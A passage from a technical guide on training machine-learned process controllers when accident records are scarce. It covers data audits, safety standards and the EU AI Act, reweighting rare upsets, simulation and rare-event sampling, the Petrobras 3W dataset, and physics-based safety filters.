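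An engineer can find influential records by removing one event at a time, repeating the training or evaluation, and noting the change. Removing a whole upset works better than removing single rows, because neighbouring rows contain much the same information. Retraining a large network for every event would be slow, so statisticians also use influence functions, which estimate the effect of a removal from the slopes of the training error. These estimates can be unreliable for neural networks.

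In the example, the ten increases make up 5 percent of the cases but carry 40 percent of the total weight, so the engineer should check them first. One may be a false recovery created by deleting an upset, or an operator may have rescued the reactor with a valve that the historian doesn't record.

A missing accident can't appear in a list of influential records, but the engineer can test how much one would change the estimate. Replacing one of the ten outcomes with a runaway lowers the estimate from 10.6 to about −189. The new controller's apparent advantage therefore depends entirely on there being no runaway in ten attempts, and ten safe attempts are consistent with a runaway risk of up to 26 percent.

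### What the standards require

AMLAS comes closest to requiring such an audit. Developers who follow it must write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data, then check the data against them. They also need separate datasets for development, for their own tests and for verification. The verification data should contain realistic conditions chosen to make the model fail. The developers mustn't see this data, because they could then fix individual failures without fixing the underlying weakness.

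AMLAS allows gaps in the data if the developers explain them. For example, it accepts that nobody can feasibly record a child running in front of a fast car. A plant could presumably explain missing data on runaways in the same way, but it would then need other evidence that the controller is safe. Many industries collect such evidence in a safety case, which the National Academies describe as setting out how safeguards will ensure safe outcomes in the expected operating conditions. AMLAS is voluntary, and its examples come mostly from driving and medicine.

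TR 5469 is a technical report, so it isn't binding either. Its original edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It also covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, the usual arrangement for a learned controller with separate trips.

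A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 on its project page *Artificial intelligence* as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will give examples of how to apply them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

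IEC 61511, the process industry's main standard for trips and other automatic safety systems, requires owners to compare how often each safety function has to act with the rate they assumed in their risk assessment. The standard has no rules for training data, but the records from this comparison are useful for counting upsets that safety systems interrupted. They could also show that a new controller is causing more trips than the plant's safety study allowed for.

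### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some checks on training data, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also identify gaps that would prevent them from complying with the Act and work out how to address them.

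The Act doesn't specify how many accidents a dataset must contain to meet this requirement. A five-year record of the polymer reactor without a runaway is arguably representative, since most five-year periods contain none, but the record is harder to call complete if the controller has to work during a cooling failure.

Most learned controllers in chemical plants and refineries probably fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production or oil refining. A power station could be covered. However, one of the Act's recitals describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect that infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't necessary for it to function. A learned trip would fit that description better than a controller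 that adjusts a boiler to save fuel.

A controller can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I and the product needs an independent safety assessment. Products covered by these laws include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. A learned device that stops a vessel from exceeding its pressure limit could qualify. Software that chooses setpoints for a whole plant, with separate trips in place, probably wouldn't. Article 10 may therefore apply to few of the optimising controllers whose data gaps this audit is meant to find.

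The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the postponed high-risk deadlines among the main changes. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the same law also amends the EU's Machinery Regulation, so a supplier of learned safety devices for compressors or other machines would need to check that regulation too.

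The Act applies to suppliers outside the EU if they sell AI systems there, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An American company supplying a high-risk controller to a power station in Belgium would therefore have to meet the same data requirements as a Belgian company.

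## How does reweighting rare events work, and where does it fail?

If an audit shows that the training data contain some upsets, but too few to have much effect on what the controller learns, the engineer can make the upset rows count for more in training, which is called reweighting. This needs no new data, and it can help if the record contains enough upsets of the right kind.

### Importance weights in a training loss

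The importance weight of a row is the frequency the engineer wants for that kind of row, divided by its frequency in the data:

$$w=\frac{\text{target frequency}}{\text{data frequency}}$$

Training then minimises a weighted average of the errors instead of a plain one:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the controller or model, and ℓᵢ is the error on row *i*. In a learned plant model, ℓᵢ could be the squared difference between the predicted and recorded next temperature. In behaviour cloning, ℓᵢ is large when the policy gives the recorded action a low probability.

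In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100,000 records come from upsets, and the engineer wants upsets to have half the total weight. Each upset record gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 5,000, and each normal record gets about 0.5. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so this is the same as giving normal records a weight of 1 and upset records a weight of 9,999.

Suppose a plant model is wrong by 0.5 K on normal records and 10 K on upsets. Without weights, the upsets contribute about 4 percent of the total squared error, so training does little to reduce the model's error on them. Weighting raises their share to 99.8 percent.

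### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision as the weighted dataset:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the effective sample size falls from 100,000 to about 40 because ten records now carry half the total weight. The drop is much smaller if the engineer gives those records a smaller share.

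| Upsets' share of the total weight | Weight of each upset record | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (no reweighting) | 1 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 101 | 50,500 |
| 10% | 1,111 | 992 |
| 50% | 9,999 | 40 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the records are independent, and ten half-hourly records could all come from two upsets. Reweighting also adds no upset records, so the model still has only ten from which to learn about upsets. The same sensitivity to rare events makes importance sampling imprecise for evaluating controllers, as *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) notes.

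### A plant model before and after weighting

In the earlier hypothetical reactor, an engineer modeled the plant by fitting a straight line to the heat released between 345 and 355 K, and the line missed the runaway at 370 K. Suppose the record also contains a few readings at 360 K. Without weights, they barely move the line. The table shows the effect of giving them half the total weight.

| Temperature (K) | Heat released | Unweighted line | Weighted line | Heat removed |
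|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 | 74 | 72 | 67 | 50 |
| 350 | 100 | 103 | 106 | 100 |
| 355 | 136 | 134 | 144 | 150 |
| 360 | 185 | 166 | 183 | 200 |
| 370 | 342 | 228 | 259 | 300 |

The error at 360 K shrinks from 19 units to about 2, which would help a controller stay below a limit there. But the model becomes less accurate in normal operation. It now predicts that a reactor at 350 K will warm up by itself, so an MPC using it would cool too much. At 370 K, where there are no data, it still predicts that the reactor will cool down.

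Weights matter most when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because they determine where it fits poorly. A curve of the right shape would fit all the readings without weights.

### Oversampling and prioritised replay

An engineer can make training draw a row more often instead of multiplying its error by a weight. This oversampling has the same effect on average, but individual training steps differ. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of rows. With 256 rows per batch and equal sampling, only about one batch in 40 would contain any of the ten upset records. In such a batch, a single record with a weight of 9,999 would count 39 times as much as the other 255 rows combined, which could change the network's parameters abruptly.

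With oversampling, about 128 rows in every batch would be upsets, so each of the ten would appear about 13 times. Training is smoother, but it still uses only the same ten records. The engineer must separate the test data before copying any rows. Otherwise, copies of one upset can end up in both the training and test sets, and the network can score better on the test by memorising it.

Dividing each update by the average weight also reduces the jolts. According to *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction* (2019), this improves learning but is hard to extend to nonlinear models such as neural networks.

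Prioritised replay needs no list of upsets. It draws a row more often when the current value estimate for that row has a large error, and it updates these priorities during training. It may therefore find upsets that nobody labelled. But readings from a broken thermometer also produce large errors, as do false recoveries created by deleting upsets, so this method needs clean data more than the others do.

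### Weighting whole runs by their results

Much of the research on reweighting for control addresses a different imbalance, in which most recorded runs are poor and a few are good. Many offline algorithms keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, so a mass of poor runs holds them back. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, weight each run by its total reward *G*:

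$$w_i=\frac{e^{G_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{G_j/\alpha}}$$

They first rescale *G* so that the worst run in the dataset scores 0 and the best scores 1. With α at 0.1, one of the values they used, the best run has about 22,000 times the weight of the worst. A second version subtracts the reward expected from each run's starting state, so that a run doesn't gain weight just because it had an easy start.

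They tested both versions on 62 datasets. The table shows results for the second version with behaviour cloning, on simulated-robot datasets that mix expert runs with random actions. A score of 100 matches the expert's performance.

| Expert runs in the data | Hopper: equal / weighted | Walker2d: equal / weighted | HalfCheetah: equal / weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 / 17 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| 5% | 4 / 97 | 1 / 103 | 2 / 14 |
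| 10% | 5 / 103 | 3 / 108 | 2 / 68 |
| 50% | 4 / 110 | 1 / 108 | 80 / 92 |

Reweighting produces very large gains once 5 or 10 percent of the runs are good. It helped much less at 1 percent, and upsets can easily make up less than 1 percent of a plant's record.

Plant data are also imbalanced in the opposite direction, with many good runs and very few disasters. Weighting by reward would then give the disasters even less influence. Suppose ordinary runs of the reactor score between 0 and 100, and one runaway scores −1,000 (invented figures). Rescaling sets the runaway's score to 0, and it gets 1/22,000 of the best run's weight. The runaway also compresses the ordinary runs' scores near the top of the range, so the best of them now gets only 2.5 times as much weight as the worst.

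Hong and colleagues use a statistic to judge how much a dataset could gain from their method. It is the variance of the rewards, counting only runs that score above average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(G-\bar G,\,0)^2\right]$$

If 99 runs score 100 and one scores −1,000, the average is 89 and this statistic is about 120, or 1 percent of the full variance. By that measure, training on a good plant record with one disaster in it would benefit little from this kind of weighting.

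### Learning a weight for every row

Weighting by total reward requires separate runs with a beginning and an end, but many plants operate continuously for months. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, avoid this by training a neural network to choose a weight for each state and action. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(s,a)\,r-\lambda_F\big(w(s')-w(s,a)\big)^2\right]-\lambda_K D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

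The first term gives more weight to rows with high rewards. The second, with strength λ_F, makes the weight of an action match the weight of the state it leads to, because a controller can't spend much time in a state without passing through the states that lead there. The last term, with strength λ_K, penalises the difference between the weighted dataset and the original.

This density-ratio weighting beat equal weights on average across 72 imbalanced datasets. It most clearly outperformed weighting whole runs when the recorded runs started from varied conditions. When the starting conditions were similar, it did no better on its own than weighting whole runs, but combining the two methods helped.

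For accident data, two details of the design matter more than the scores. First, the last term is partly meant to stop the network from concentrating on a few rare rows, such as ten upsets in 100,000 records. Second, the weights also apply to the part of training that keeps the policy close to the data, so the policy is less constrained where the weights are low. Hong and colleagues got better results when they also weighted the reward-seeking part in the same way. They suspect that otherwise the policy would exploit overvalued actions in low-weight states.

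### Events with no records

As in off-policy evaluation, reweighting can't make up for events that never appear in the data. Extra weight on other upsets may even give a false impression of progress. In the audited training set, 14 of the 20 upsets came from warm feed, so raising the weight of all 20 would mostly improve the controller's handling of warm feed.

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) tested this limit on simulated robots that earn rewards for moving and receive penalties for breaking safety rules. Reweighting worked when the dataset covered the full range of behaviour. It worked poorly on a "tempting" dataset, in which most runs are rewarding but unsafe and few are safe, because the necessary data were missing.

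Their remedy is to generate new stretches of high-reward, low-cost data with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples. On tempting datasets for six tasks, the average cost of the resulting controllers ranged from 2 to 89 percent of the limit. Behaviour cloning exceeded the limit on all six tasks. COptiDICE, which corrects the data distribution with learned weights, exceeded it on four, with costs about three or four times the limit.

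Staying within the limit sometimes greatly reduced performance. In a simulated drone task, OASIS earned about a fifth of the reward that cloning did. The limit was also set on the average total cost, at 20 per run, and Bloor and colleagues consider this kind of constraint too weak for most plants. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding all violations is still difficult.

The OASIS data were also missing something different from what a plant's data lack. A tempting dataset contains many violations, so a network can learn their cost. OASIS learns its cost estimates from the same dataset, so if it contained no runaways, the network would have no example of a runaway's cost.

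### Making rare events common in a simulator

A simulator lets an engineer produce rare events as often as needed, then use weights to restore their true frequency. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, work out how. If an event has a true chance ε per step and the simulator produces it with chance ε̂, the weights are

$$w=\begin{cases}\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon & \text{if the event happens}\\ (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon) & \text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}$$

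Suppose a coolant pump fails in one step out of 10,000, and the simulator makes it fail in one out of ten. Each simulated failure gets a weight of 0.001, and every other step gets about 1.11. In 100,000 simulated steps the pump fails about 10,000 times, and together these failures count as ten, which matches the real failure rate. The estimate of what happens after a failure is then based on about 10,000 examples, whereas reweighting a plant's record of the same length would leave only about ten.

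The method also sets how often the event is simulated. The best rate is the event's share of the total value at stake in a state. If pump failures account for 5 points of the expected loss and normal running for 10, the simulator should produce a failure one time in three. These amounts are unknown at first, so the algorithm starts at one in two and adjusts the rate as its estimates improve. Frank and colleagues tested it on randomly generated problems and a large network-planning task, and report that it did well compared with ordinary learning.

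The engineer has to know the event's true probability, ε. If they enter one in 100,000 for a pump that fails ten times as often, every failure will get a tenth of the weight it should. The method also assumes that the controller's actions don't affect whether the event happens. That may be true of a pump failure, but it isn't true of a runaway reaction that the controller causes by adding too much initiator.

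*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removes the need to know in advance which events matter. It alternates between improving the controller and changing the simulated conditions, such as wind or friction. It searches for conditions that make its estimate of how to improve the controller less noisy, and these tend to be the rare ones with large consequences.

One test of OFFER used a standard problem in which a weak car must climb out of a valley. In 1 percent of runs, the landscape shifts and the penalties are 1,000 times as large. If the runs were equally long, that 1 percent would account for about 91 percent of the expected penalty. OFFER learned substantially better controllers than the same method without adjusted sampling.

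In this test, though, the program could adjust only the probability of the shifted landscape, so it didn't have to find the important event among many. At a plant, someone would still have to build the failed pump or blocked valve into the simulator before any program could sample it.

### Weights for interrupted upsets

Weights can also correct for censoring. Statisticians weight each uninterrupted case by one divided by its probability of remaining uninterrupted, so that it also represents similar cases that were interrupted.

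In the earlier invented record of 60 upsets, suppose that operators intervened more often when the temperature rose fast:

| Temperature rise | Upsets | Ended by operators | Left alone | Reached 360 K | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40 | 12 | 28 | 1 | 40/28 = 1.43 |
| Fast | 20 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 20/4 = 5 |

Without weights, 2 of the 32 upsets left alone (6 percent) reached 360 K. With weights, the estimate is 1.43 + 5 = 6.4 of all 60 upsets, or 11 percent. The effective sample size is about 23.

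The true figure is at least a third, since 20 of the 60 upsets would have run away without intervention. The weights correct only for the rate of rise, but operators also respond to signs that the historian may not store, such as a noisy pump. Adding more of those signs to the data would improve the estimate.

The weight of an upset that lasts several steps is 1 divided by the product of the chances that operators let it continue at each step. If operators end a fifth of the remaining upsets in each half-hour step, an upset still running after three steps has a weight of 1/0.8³, or about 1.95.

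Beyond the trip point, a reactor has zero chance of being left alone, so the weight is infinite. Weights can therefore help estimate how often a reactor would reach its trip point if operators did not intervene, but not what would happen if the trip failed.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

Suppose again that adding initiator at 356 K tripped the reactor in three of ten recorded cases. If the engineer gives all ten rows a weight of 100, trips still make up 30 percent of the total weight. If only the three trips get a weight of 100, their share rises to 300 out of 307, or 98 percent. Weighting by state and action changes how much these rows influence training, while weighting by outcome also changes how dangerous the action appears.

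Return weighting distorts risk in the opposite direction. In their work on weighting whole runs, Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a coin flip that pays 0 or 1. If only runs that earned more than 0.8 keep any weight, every remaining run is a coin flip that paid 1. Flipping the coin then appears to earn 1, when it earns 0.5 on average and is the worse choice. In the earlier example of hot running, one runaway in 5,000 hours was enough to show that running hot loses money, but keeping only the profitable hours would remove that runaway from the data.

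The researchers also tested their method on three simple control problems in which a random action replaced the chosen one 10 percent of the time, and the method still did better than equal weighting. These random actions were frequent, so the tests didn't pose the same problem as an action that is usually profitable but in rare cases leads to disaster.

Upweighting accidents is most dangerous in behaviour cloning, because a clone copies whatever the data contain. In the earlier example with 200 cases at 356 K, operators increased the feed 10 times, so an ordinary clone would increase it 5 percent of the time. If three of those increases ended in a trip and each of the three were given a weight of 100, the clone would increase the feed 62 percent of the time.

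The engineer should instead give extra weight to the rows in which operators brought the reactor back. The five-year record had 84 such rows out of about 87,600. A weight of 100 would raise their share of the total weight from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, and the effective sample size would still be about 9,900.

Reweighting can also fail in offline reinforcement learning, even though the rewards penalize trips. Conservative Q-learning raises the value of each recorded action. If the weights also apply to that increase, actions that led to accidents get a larger increase, which the accident penalty must outweigh.

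### Correcting the probabilities

A model trained with upsets at half the total weight will greatly overestimate how likely they are. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng give a correction in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001). Logistic regression predicts the logarithm of the odds of an event from a constant plus a multiple of each input. When the training data contain too many events, only the constant needs to change, provided the model has the right form. The engineer subtracts

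$$\ln\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right)$$

where τ is the true share of events and ȳ is their share in the training data. With a true share of 10 in 100,000 and a weighted share of one half, the amount is ln 9,999, or about 9.2. For the predicted probabilities, this is equivalent to dividing the odds by 9,999:

| Probability from the weighted model | Corrected probability |
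|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% |

A controller that used the uncorrected 50 percent to weigh the harm of a runaway would reject almost every action. In the earlier start-up example, the better action depended on whether the risk was one in a hundred or two in a hundred, so the correction has to be accurate enough to tell these apart. This is difficult because the true share is uncertain. Even if upsets are independent, a count of ten is consistent with an underlying average from about 5 to 18.

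### Large networks that ignore their weights

Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) that weights can lose their effect in large neural networks. They trained image classifiers with very different class weights. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but this effect faded as training continued.

This is probably because a large network can fit every training example. Once the error on a row is close to zero, multiplying it by 9,999 makes little difference. Byrd and Lipton found that some techniques that constrain a network, such as penalising large internal weights, restored part of the effect of reweighting.

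Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues later argued in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) that the weights lose influence because the usual loss function shrinks exponentially as a classifier grows more confident. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their influence even in networks that fit all the data.

These results concern classifiers, but the robot experiments show that weights can matter a great deal for control, perhaps because the robot data contained conflicting examples. An expert and a random program take different actions in similar states, and a policy can't copy both, so the weights determine which one it follows. Ten upset records far from all other records create no such conflict, so a large network could fit them with or without extra weight and still be wrong about the next upset.

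### When reweighting is worth using

Reweighting is most useful for a learned plant model, which predicts what will happen rather than copying past actions. It is worth trying when the record has at least a few dozen separate upsets with the same cause and varied responses to them, and the unweighted model predicts these upsets noticeably worse than normal operation. The weights should depend on the state and action, not on how the event ended. If they have to depend on the outcome, engineers must know its true frequency well enough to correct the model's probabilities afterwards.

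An engineer can check whether the weights help by leaving out one whole upset at a time, training on the rest with and without weights, and comparing the predictions for the missing upset. The same test helps to choose the size of the weights. Small weights are a sensible starting point, since in the example of 100,000 records, giving the rare records 1 percent of the total weight only halved the effective sample size.

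Recovering deleted data first is better still. The audit of the polymer reactor found 23 upsets caused by warm feed, of which only 14 were in the training set. Restoring the other nine gives the model new examples, which a higher weight on the 14 can't do. With all 23 in the training set, moderate weights could probably improve the model's predictions for warm feed. The logs also listed two pump failures, but even if the engineer restores both, two examples are too few for weights to be reliable. The faulty thermometer doesn't appear in the record at all, so the engineer needs another source of data for it.

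## What can replace accident data that does not exist?

When a plant's records contain no examples of a type of accident, engineers can look for them elsewhere, usually in a simulator or at other plants. They can also restrict the controller's actions so that its safety depends less on accident data.

### From a hazard study to a training set

The HAZOP study that most plants already have lists accidents worth simulating. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020), for example, includes part of a HAZOP sheet for an exothermic stirred-tank reactor, with two main hazards and the events that could start them. An entry for the polymer reactor might give "no coolant flow" as the deviation, a stopped pump as the cause, thermal runaway as the consequence, and an alarm and the 360 K trip as the safeguards.

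A simulator needs numbers, so the engineer turns each part of the entry into a set of values. In this invented plan, every combination gets one run:

| Part of the entry | Values to simulate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant pump stops | 0, 10, 20, 35 or 50% of the flow remains | 5 |
| State of the reactor | Six temperatures, each with four amounts of unreacted initiator | 24 |
| Condition of the jacket | Clean, partly fouled or badly fouled | 3 |
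| Response | None, or one of four changes to feed and coolant | 5 |
| Trip | Works or fails | 2 |

That makes 3,600 runs. In half of them the trip fails, so the simulated reactor continues to its natural peak. The engineer can then see which upsets would have run away, which can't be observed on the real plant because the trip intervenes first. The plan also varies the response, which rarely varies in plant records.

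The simulator stores the state, action and next state at each step, and the engineer labels each run as settled, tripped or runaway. All the runs can help train a plant model. For offline reinforcement learning, the engineer also computes the rewards, gives each runaway a large penalty and marks it as the end of the run. Behaviour cloning should use only the runs with a good response.

The labels may show that the controller can't prevent some accidents. If the reactor trips 20 minutes after reaching 352 K, a controller that acts every half hour can't prevent the trip, however much training it gets.

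A HAZOP study can also miss the cause of a major accident. Sudarshan and Seider (2024), in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, note that the studies at Texas City did not identify the root cause of the 2005 explosion.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

An engineer could instead add random disturbances to a simulator and wait for an accident, but this is slow. *Process Accident Prediction Using Transition-Path Sampling* (2016) gives the example of an accident that happens once in five years and lasts five hours. Producing 100 of these by chance would take about 500 years of simulated operation, nearly all of it uneventful.

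Rare-event sampling finds simulated failures faster by concentrating on runs that come close to failure. Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, used a version called subset simulation on a small simulated power grid with two wind farms. They simulated a short circuit under different combinations of three loads and two wind speeds. The generators lost stability in about one case in 2,000.

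The method first runs 1,000 random cases and keeps the 100 with the smallest stability margin. It makes small random changes to those 100 to produce 900 more cases that are at least as close to failure as the threshold set by the first 100. It repeats this until at least a tenth of a batch is unstable. Here that took about four batches, or 3,700 runs. The first three batches each narrowed the search to the worst tenth, and on average 489 of the 1,000 cases in the last batch were unstable. The estimated probability is therefore

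$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.489=0.000489$$

| Method | Runs | Unstable cases found | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation | 3,700 | 489 | 33% |
| Random simulation | 3,700 | 1.6 | 69% |
| Random simulation | 100,000 | 48 | 14% |

Liu and colleagues repeated the 3,700-run comparison 100 times, and 22 of the random searches found no unstable case, so an engineer relying on any one of those 22 would have estimated the risk as zero.

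The 489 cases provide less information than their number suggests, because many are slight variations on the same few. The 3,700 runs estimated the probability about as well as 19,000 random ones would have. The advantage is greater for rarer failures. *SCARCE* (2026) explains that the number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of 1/*P* in subset simulation, where *P* is the probability of failure, but with 1/*P* itself in random simulation. With batches of 1,000, subset simulation would need about 5,500 runs for a one-in-a-million failure, whereas random simulation would need a million runs to produce one such failure on average.

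*Understanding Rare Safety and Reliability Events Using Forward-Flux Sampling* (Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues, 2021) applies a related method to a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The method sets a series of temperature thresholds between normal and abnormal operation. Whenever a run crosses one, the method starts several new runs from that point and tracks which ones cross the next.

In their later work, Sudarshan and Seider used a branching version of this method to label each crossing point with its chance of ending in the abnormal state. Suppose ten runs start from a point at 356 K and three of them reach 358 K, where their chances of a runaway are 20, 30 and 40 percent (invented numbers). The chance at the starting point is then

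$$\frac{0.2+0.3+0.4}{10}=0.09$$

or 9 percent. A learner gets more from this than from a simple label of "accident" or "no accident", because it can see the danger growing.

Random noise caused all the abnormal events in these reactor studies. In the 2021 study, the reaction died out and the reactor cooled from about 800 K to below 500 K, so the event was also a loss of production. Noise alone would not reproduce a failed pump, so the sampling is probably best used within a HAZOP scenario. It could search for the combinations of fouling and unreacted initiator that turn a partial loss of cooling into a runaway.

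The engineer should be careful when cleaning the results. Sudarshan and Seider discard points whose probability is far from the average at their threshold, to improve the model's predictions. On the polymer reactor, that filter might remove one of the most useful cases, a tank at an ordinary temperature with an unusual amount of unreacted initiator.

### Errors in the simulator

A controller trained on simulated accidents also learns the simulator's mistakes. Engineers usually check a simulator against normal operation because they have data for it, but a simulator can pass this check and still be wrong about accidents.

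Suppose the simulator for the earlier hypothetical reactor has the right equations but uses a growth in heat release of 30 percent for every 5 K, when the real figure is 36 percent.

| Temperature (K) | Real heat released | Simulated heat released | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 355 | 136 | 130 | 150 |
| 360 | 185 | 169 | 200 |
| 365 | 252 | 220 | 250 |
| 370 | 342 | 286 | 300 |
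| 375 | 465 | 371 | 350 |

The simulator's error is at most 6 units up to 355 K, which an engineer might accept. However, it predicts a runaway only above about 372 K, instead of 365 K. An upset that reaches 368 K therefore gets the label "settled", although the real reactor would have run away. A million runs would repeat this error, and rare-event sampling would give a precise estimate of the runaway risk that is too low.

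The engineer can vary the simulator's uncertain constants between runs, for example by using growth rates from 28 to 40 percent, so that the controller has to work across the whole range. This doesn't help if the equations are wrong, which Bloor and colleagues call structural uncertainty. For example, changing the constants can't add a side reaction that starts at 380 K if the simulator's equations leave it out.

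A controller can also continue training on the plant. Bloor and colleagues describe a method for bioprocesses that first trains a policy on an approximate model, then adapts it to the real process. This adaptation corrects errors only in the conditions the plant reaches, which should not include a runaway.

Data from upsets give a better test. The engineer can start the simulator from the state recorded before each trip and compare the predicted temperature rise with the measured one up to 360 K. Above that temperature, small laboratory tests can measure how fast the mixture heats up without cooling.

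### Real, simulated and hand-drawn oil-well events

The Brazilian oil company Petrobras has published a dataset that combines simulated events with real ones. It is called 3W because its cases come from three sources and concern oil wells. According to *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025), the current version contains 2,228 cases, of which 1,119 are real, 1,089 simulated and 20 hand-drawn.

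| Type of case | Real | Simulated | Hand-drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 594 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow instability | 343 | 0 | 0 |
| Hydrate (an ice-like solid) in the service line | 57 | 150 | 0 |
| Scale in the production choke valve | 36 | 0 | 10 |
| Severe slugging (surges of liquid and gas) | 32 | 74 | 0 |
| Unexpected closure of the downhole safety valve | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Hydrate in the production line | 14 | 81 | 0 |
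| Rapid loss of productivity | 11 | 439 | 0 |
| Sudden restriction in the production choke valve | 6 | 215 | 0 |
| Sudden increase in water and sediment | 4 | 114 | 10 |

The real cases come from 42 wells and span about 12 years. Of the 525 real cases with an undesirable event, 343 involve flow instability, leaving 182 for the other eight types. Most of these events threaten production rather than lives, so serious accidents are presumably even rarer.

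The dataset covers twice as many wells as its first version, from 2019. It has many more real cases of some rare events, such as hydrates in the production line, which went from 3 to 14. But sudden choke restrictions stayed at 6, and sudden increases in water and sediment fell from 5 to 4. These counts don't give the true frequency of each event, because the dataset includes only events that Petrobras had archived and experts had labelled.

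The simulated cases come from one model of a single well and contain no measurement noise. The simulation imitates a hydrate blocking a pipe by closing a valve at a steady rate. For the hand-drawn cases, experts sketched how each variable would behave, and software digitised the scanned sketches. Vargas and colleagues note that this method covers only well-known patterns and may reflect the experts' biases.

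Mixing real and simulated cases creates another risk, because a model that classifies whole cases could score well by recognising the simulator instead of a sudden choke restriction. Every entirely normal case is real, while 215 of the 221 restrictions are simulated. The simulated cases also have no data for the 20 variables added since the first version. Testing on real cases would expose this problem, but only six of the restrictions are real. Even a model that detected all six could miss up to 39 percent of such events, by the same calculation as for the Texas City startups.

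Petrobras designed the 3W dataset for detecting events early, so its labels identify the event but not the best response. A detector trained on 3W could signal when a controller should hand over to an operator, but the controller would need other data to learn how to recover from the event.

### Pooling records from several sites

Companies could also combine their records. *Unlocking Data-driven Solutions for Oil Wells Monitoring*, a post about 3W by its developers, argues that rare events become less rare when several oil companies contribute labelled data.

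Pooling data from similar plants helps most clearly with simple frequencies. If one plant has had two coolant pump failures in five years, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.4 a year. Twenty similar plants with two failures each in the same period would narrow this to between 0.29 and 0.54 a year (the counts are invented). An engineer who simulates pump failures needs this rate to weight them correctly in training.

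Pooling data helps less with the rarest accidents. Showing that a tower like Texas City's has a risk below 1 in 10,000 per startup would take 8,000 years with one tower and still take 80 years with a hundred, assuming they were all alike.

Readings from different plants are not directly comparable in practice. A rise from 350 to 358 K may be an emergency in one reactor and routine in another with a different product or a larger cooling jacket. It would help to convert readings into comparable quantities, such as heat released as a share of cooling capacity, and to test the model on a plant excluded from its training data. Even matching the instruments takes work. Vargas and colleagues list as a limitation of the 3W dataset that nobody verified the original units or which historian tag corresponded to which variable. Those data came from a single company.

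Near misses are harder to pool across plants than pump failures, because a plant that records many near misses may be dangerous or may just be better at reporting them. The counts would be easier to compare if plants agreed on a definition that software can apply, such as any reading within 3 K of the trip temperature.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. Operating records can reveal production rates and recipes, and companies may worry that records of near misses will be used against them in court. Removing the plant's name offers little protection if only one site makes the product. Companies could instead share counts and running hours, or use federated learning, in which each site trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's updates. Neither method lets an outsider check whether a site first deleted records of its upsets.

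### Physical limits and safety filters

Some limits can be calculated from physics, without accident examples. For example, a hypothetical reactor at 350 K receives its reactant gradually, and a laboratory test shows that each kilogram of unreacted material could heat the contents by 0.2 K if cooling stopped. To stay below 360 K after a complete loss of cooling, the reactor must never hold more than 50 kg of unreacted material. The controller therefore has to stop the feed when the amount, estimated by mass balance, reaches 50 kg. At 355 K, the limit falls to 25 kg.

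A safety filter can enforce such limits by checking each proposed action. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*(*s*), which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. In one common form, each step may reduce *h* by no more than a fixed fraction κ:

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(s_t)$$

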